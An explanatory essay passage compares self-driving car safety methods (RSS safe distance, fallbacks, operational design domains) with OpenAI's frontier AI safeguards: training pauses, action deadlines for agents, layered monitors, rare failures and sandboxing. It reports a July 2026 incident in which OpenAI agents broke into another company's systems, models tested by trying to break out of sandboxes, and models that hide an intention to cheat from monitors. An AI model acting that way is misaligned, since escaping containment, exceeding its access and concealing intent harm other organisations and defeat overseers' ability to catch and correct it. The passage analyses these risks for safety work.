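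Training meets the fallback condition better than driving does, because pausing a run does not endanger passengers or risk a rear-end collision. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

The trigger is much weaker. The RSS safe distance accounts for the car accelerating at its maximum rate, a_max, during its response time. OpenAI's deadline is also a response time, but no formula limits what the agents can do in the meantime. If the deadline is ten minutes and each agent acts every five seconds, one agent takes 120 actions before the pause, and a thousand agents take 120,000. A cap on the rate and kind of actions would limit what agents can do in a training run, as a_max does for a car, and engineers could prove that their software enforces it.

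OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two layers each fail once in a thousand cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Independence is doubtful when both layers guard against the same model. OpenAI's monitors work better on a model that writes out its intention to cheat, and a model whose training has gone wrong may also not write it out. The 2022 pull-over simulation had a comparable weakness, because its fallback reused the planner's code.

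Rare failures are hard to detect in advance in both cars and language models. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer worried about faults too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to appear in use. If a model behaves dangerously in one session out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 sessions will miss the fault about nine times in ten. At a million sessions a day, the fault would occur about ten times daily. The same discussion includes a warning that people who set out to build an argument for safety may reason towards the answer they want. OpenAI's dissenting report addresses this risk. A theorem prover gives stronger protection against it, but only for claims that someone has written as formulas.

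OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, and tests these barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. It said the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into another company's systems, showed that sandboxing alone is not enough. A closed network resembles a narrow operational design domain because the company controls what the model can reach and can state its assumptions as exact rules. After release, the model interacts with open systems and unknown users, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, which nobody can yet state as a formula to prove.
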